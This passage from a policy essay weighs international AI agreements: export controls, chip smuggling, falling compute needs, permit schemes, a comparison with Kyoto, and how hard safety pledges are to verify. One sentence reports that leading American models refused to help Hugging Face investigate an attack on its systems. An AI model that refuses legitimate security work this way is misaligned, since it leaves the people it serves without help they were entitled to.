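The November rule was a response to remote access, which lets a Chinese developer rent American chips in a third country and train a model there without importing anything. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. If that is accurate, the rule could work, and Chinese developers had come to depend heavily on rented American hardware.

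Smuggling is another leak. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade statistics offer a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Accounting differences could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

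China's own production won't close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. WireScreen counted 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

Chinese developers are not far behind despite having less compute. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days after Fable 5 returned, and independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, leading American models refused to help, so its staff used GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

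A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A pact among American companies might therefore hold back a dangerous capability for less than a year before a version of it became freely available. American cloud companies may also help it spread. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage also gives Chinese models a platform.

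### When the same capability needs less compute

Better algorithms threaten concentration more directly, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

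California's SB 53 uses this figure as its threshold. The law would not cover a developer that never crossed it, however capable its models were. It may still cover Anthropic, because Kaplan's statement does not rule out larger models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after t years. The last column of the table shows roughly how many H100 chips could do the work in 90 days, if each runs at 40 per cent of a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

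| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |

After about fifteen months, the training compute needed for the capability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Inspectors can find 32,000 chips fairly easily from their power supply and cooling, but a cluster of 900 would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

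This calculation probably exaggerates how fast outsiders catch up, because many algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical technique that makes a very large training run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. Developers also keep their best methods secret. If outsiders' efficiency grew only threefold a year, they would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, about four times the figure in the table.

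Kaplan's disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether monitoring compute can still support an international agreement. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect on these proposals depends largely on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a copy would still need 10²⁶ after a threefold improvement in efficiency.

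Nesov's reply is reasonable for the next year or so, but it only postpones the problem if efficiency keeps improving. Inspectors can use compute monitoring to keep a particular capability out of reach for only a limited time. They have a better chance of keeping track of the frontier developers, because those developers apply the same algorithms to far more chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and most of it goes to companies that are already large.

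Compute also matters for research, since developers need it to test ideas. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for that purpose. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Under this formula, halving a developer's research compute while keeping its labour the same would slow its progress by about 27 per cent (0.5⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 0.73). The exponents are assumptions, so this figure is a rough estimate. Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict research compute as a whole, which would be harder to evade than a threshold for a single training run.

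Christoph proposes tradable permits for compute, modelled on Europe's carbon market. Developers would need permits for high-stakes training runs, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer, so safety would save them money. But the same number of arithmetic operations yields more capability every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide traps as much heat in 2026 as it did in 2005. At a sixfold annual gain, regulators would have to cut the total number of permits by 83 per cent a year to hold capability steady. The EU lowers its carbon cap by only a few per cent a year, and even that provokes fierce opposition.

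### Speed, military value and who pays

Kyoto took seven years and two months to enter into force. The same length of time before December 2026 was October 2019, a month before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Development has since become faster. AP (2026) reported in November that the evaluator METR had found Anthropic was building its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A president who delays an AI commitment may therefore do as much damage as one who withdraws from it.

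The two cases also differ in military value. Burning coal gives a country no weapon, but advanced AI could help armed forces with planning, intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) notes that the US government has given such uses as a reason for its export controls. A government that suspects a rival of secretly breaking an AI agreement has far more to fear than one that suspects a rival of burning extra coal. Presidents of both parties will therefore be reluctant to accept limits if they cannot check that rivals are complying.

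The costs also fall on different people. Kyoto would have raised energy prices for nearly every American household, whereas testing a model for an extra month mainly costs its developer and the developer's customers. This makes an AI pledge easier to make, since few voters will object to it, but few will notice if a company quietly drops it.

### What outsiders can check

Inspectors can count compute more easily than they can judge safety. Cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour, as Christoph points out. Regulators may also be able to confirm where a chip is. Tavenner (2026) says in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that policymakers increasingly favour such location checks to catch smugglers. But a chip's location does not show who is renting it or what it is computing. A developer could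 also split a large training run into smaller jobs that each stay below a threshold.

Checking a safety pledge requires someone to look inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far this can go at present. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access, and METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Even with the full evidence, researchers from both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

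Compliance with Kyoto was easier to check than compliance with AI developers' commitments, because a country reveals little to its rivals by publishing its fuel consumption. An AI developer may have a legitimate commercial reason to hide the facts that would prove it was keeping its commitments.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It also reports how it divides its compute and how well it oversees its AI agents. If other developers did the same, outsiders could compare companies before and after an election. For now, the evaluators work at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw under pressure from investors or a new president.
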